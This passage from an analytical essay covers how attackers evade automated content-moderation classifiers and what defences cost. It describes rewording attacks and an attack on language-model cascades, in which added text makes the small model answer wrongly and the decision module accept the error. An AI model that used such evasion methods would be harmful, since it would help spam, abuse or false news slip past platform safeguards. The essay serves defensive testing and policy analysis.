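A limit on attempts works against both. In the example, a platform that sends an author's second near-copy to a moderator keeps the catch rate close to 84.6%. The limit burdens honest people trying to fix a rejected post and newsrooms that publish many similar updates. The platform also has to compare posts across accounts, because an attacker may use several.

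The DSA limits how much a platform can hide by requiring it to give reasons when it restricts a post and to disclose any use of automation. These reasons help people appeal, but they also help attackers, as Jian and colleagues' attack showed. A reasonable compromise is to name the broken rule at once and leave any discussion of particular words to a human reviewer on appeal.

### What human review adds

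Many attacks stop at the first version that gets past the classifier, so their examples often score just below the threshold. Moderators can look for these examples by reading every post that narrowly passes.

Suppose the platform in the example receives a million posts a day, and 10,000 of them fall in this band. If the band contains 400 of the 540 reworded posts and moderators recognise 90% of those, they remove 360. The catch rate rises back to 88.2%, not counting any ordinary misses the moderators also find. Reviewing the band at a minute per post takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time moderators. An attacker who could see the scores would keep rewording a post until it fell below the band, so review works best when the scores are hidden.

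Kleinberg and colleagues found that rewrites can fool people too. Too many false alarms can also wear moderators down. Human review is therefore a second check with different weaknesses, and it should be tested just as the classifier is.

Appeals correct errors in the other direction. Under the DSA, users can take a dispute to an independent body, and these bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This is not the platforms' general error rate, because people mostly dispute decisions they believe are wrong. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts complaints about harmful posts that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so users can challenge a successful evasion as well. But the challenge comes long after publication, when most readers may already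 have seen the post.

### Several models and other signals

A platform can run two different classifiers and block a post if either one flags it. If half of the 540 reworded posts also got past the second classifier, roughly the rate in Jian and colleagues' tests, it would stop the other 270 and raise the catch rate to 87.3%. But more harmless posts would be blocked too. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, the pair could flag almost 2%. The second classifier also helps less once attackers test their posts on the live service, because they are then searching for wording that gets past both.

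Rewording a post does not change who sent it, where its links lead or how many accounts posted the same thing around the same time. Przybyła and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that credibility checkers use: writing style, the truth of the claims, and the context in social and traditional media. A system that uses all three is harder to fool with synonyms. But attackers can manipulate context too. MALCOM did this with fake comments, and Przybyła and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial examples fooled a detector of automated accounts. Using context also requires platforms to collect more data about users, and it can count against people who have just joined.

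### The cheap first stage

Running a large model on every post is expensive, so some platforms use a cascade, in which a cheap model checks everything and passes only some of it to a better one. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a live system of this kind for video at TikTok. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and passes 2.5% of the traffic to a model with about 7 billion parameters, which judges it. The cascade costs 1.5% as much as running the large model on everything, and in live tests it increased the number of automatic moderation actions by 41%.

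If the first stage passes on a share $a$ of prohibited posts and the large model catches a share $b$ of those, the system catches a share $a \times b$ of all prohibited posts. If rewording causes the first stage to drop 30% of prohibited posts, the system can catch at most 70%, however good the large model is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of missed violations, but their offline accuracy tests could not measure it because the samples included only videos that the first stage had passed on.

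*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) tested an attack on cascades in which a small model gives an answer and a decision module either accepts it or sends the text to a large model. The attack added text designed to make the small model answer wrongly and the decision module accept the error. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Component | GPT-2 and Phi-3-medium | Grok 3 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 |
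|---|---|---|
| Whole cascade | 78%, 21% | 94%, 74.5% |
| Large model alone | 76%, 63% | 94%, 88% |
| Small model alone | 48%, 16% | 81.5%, 71% |
| Decision module | 86.5%, 18% | 96%, 74% |

Both cascades were at least as accurate as their large models without an attack, but they did far worse under attack. The researchers prepared the added text on the older pair and reused it unchanged on the commercial models, so an attack designed for the commercial pair might do more damage.

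Let $q$ be the share of texts for which the system accepts the small model's answer, and let $e_{\text{small}}$ and $e_{\text{large}}$ be the two models' error rates on those texts. The cascade's extra error, compared with using the large model for everything, is

$$q\,(e_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{large}})$$

An attacker can increase it by making the small model err more often or the system stop early more often. Improving the large model does not help with texts that never reach it.

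These results do not transfer directly to moderation, because the attack added text instead of rewording it and none of the classification tasks involved moderating posts. Filters for unnatural text recovered part of the lost accuracy. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped 79% of attacks but also interfered with 46% of ordinary inputs. A fluent rewording might not trigger such a filter.

The structural problem is still serious enough to change how a platform should test. Sun and colleagues advise against very small or poorly calibrated decision modules, and recommend watching for unusual changes in how many texts reach the large model. A platform can also send a random sample of dropped posts to the large model. In a cascade like TikTok's, checking 1% of the dropped traffic would increase the large model's work by 39%, while checking 0.1% would increase it by only about 4%. On a service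 with 100 million uploads a day, the smaller sample would still include nearly 100,000 uploads.

### Between the laboratory and the platform

Most published attacks target researchers' own copies of classifiers, and the attacker can usually see numerical scores and make many queries. Real services are harder to attack because they also consider the account that posted the text and may change their models from one week to the next. But people trying to evade them share tricks, invent code words and switch to images when text fails, whereas a laboratory program follows one method.

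Tests of live services, such as those of Perspective and Twitch's AutoMod, are rare, and researchers often lack even basic data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Better access to public posts would help researchers measure what filters miss, but it would not let them query the filters.

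The platforms are therefore in the best position to run these tests, and they need to repeat them whenever the model, the cleaning steps or the users' slang changes. Computing costs are modest. At the rate reported in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacking GPT-4o with 400 texts would cost about $28. If three people each relabel all 400 altered texts, at a minute per text, the work takes 20 hours in total. Posts that users reported after the filter had passed them are also useful test cases, because they show the disguises people are using now.

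### Publishing attack tools

Anyone can download the toolkits and BODEGA, including people who want to spread spam or false news. The argument against publishing them is that they save an attacker months of work, while a defender has to fix every weakness they reveal. Small sites are most at risk, because they often use standard public models and have nobody to retrain the models.

Przybyła and colleagues released BODEGA so that developers could test a classifier before deploying it and compare defences under the same conditions. Without public tools, a site would have to rely on a vendor's accuracy figures, which are almost no guide to how easily people can evade the classifier. Keeping the tools secret would not protect the site for long either, since spammers and ordinary users find ways to disguise text without them.

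On balance, researchers should publish general methods, but not material that works immediately against a particular service. A ranked list of words that change the decisions of one company's live filter gives an attacker nearly everything needed to evade it, and other developers learn little from it. The researcher should report such a list to the company privately, allow time for a fix and then publish the method with a few harmless examples.

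### The censorship objection

Some critics object to the filtering itself. They argue that a program that decides what people may publish is a censor, and that making it harder to evade makes censorship more effective. Technical work can't settle this objection, because robustness measures how well a filter enforces a rule, whether or not the rule is just. Training a filter to catch spammers who reword their messages would also help it catch activists who disguise banned words.

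Defenders of filtering reply that human moderators alone cannot keep up with hundreds of millions of posts, and that unfiltered abuse also drives people out of public discussion. They can point to legal safeguards such as stated reasons, appeals and independent review. But in the same October 2025 findings, the Commission said that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research into how platforms can use language models while respecting free expression. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, began this work after language models had taken over much of the content review.

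The objection is stronger for some classifiers than for others. Few people would defend a right to send phishing links, and a wrongly blocked link is easy to check. Using credibility classifiers as automatic censors is much harder to justify, because their training labels, like some of BODEGA's, may reflect an outlet's bias or a style of writing instead of whether a text is true. A classifier trained on such labels can reasonably help fact-checkers choose what to read first, but it shouldn't delete news stories on its own, however accurate or resistant to attack it is.
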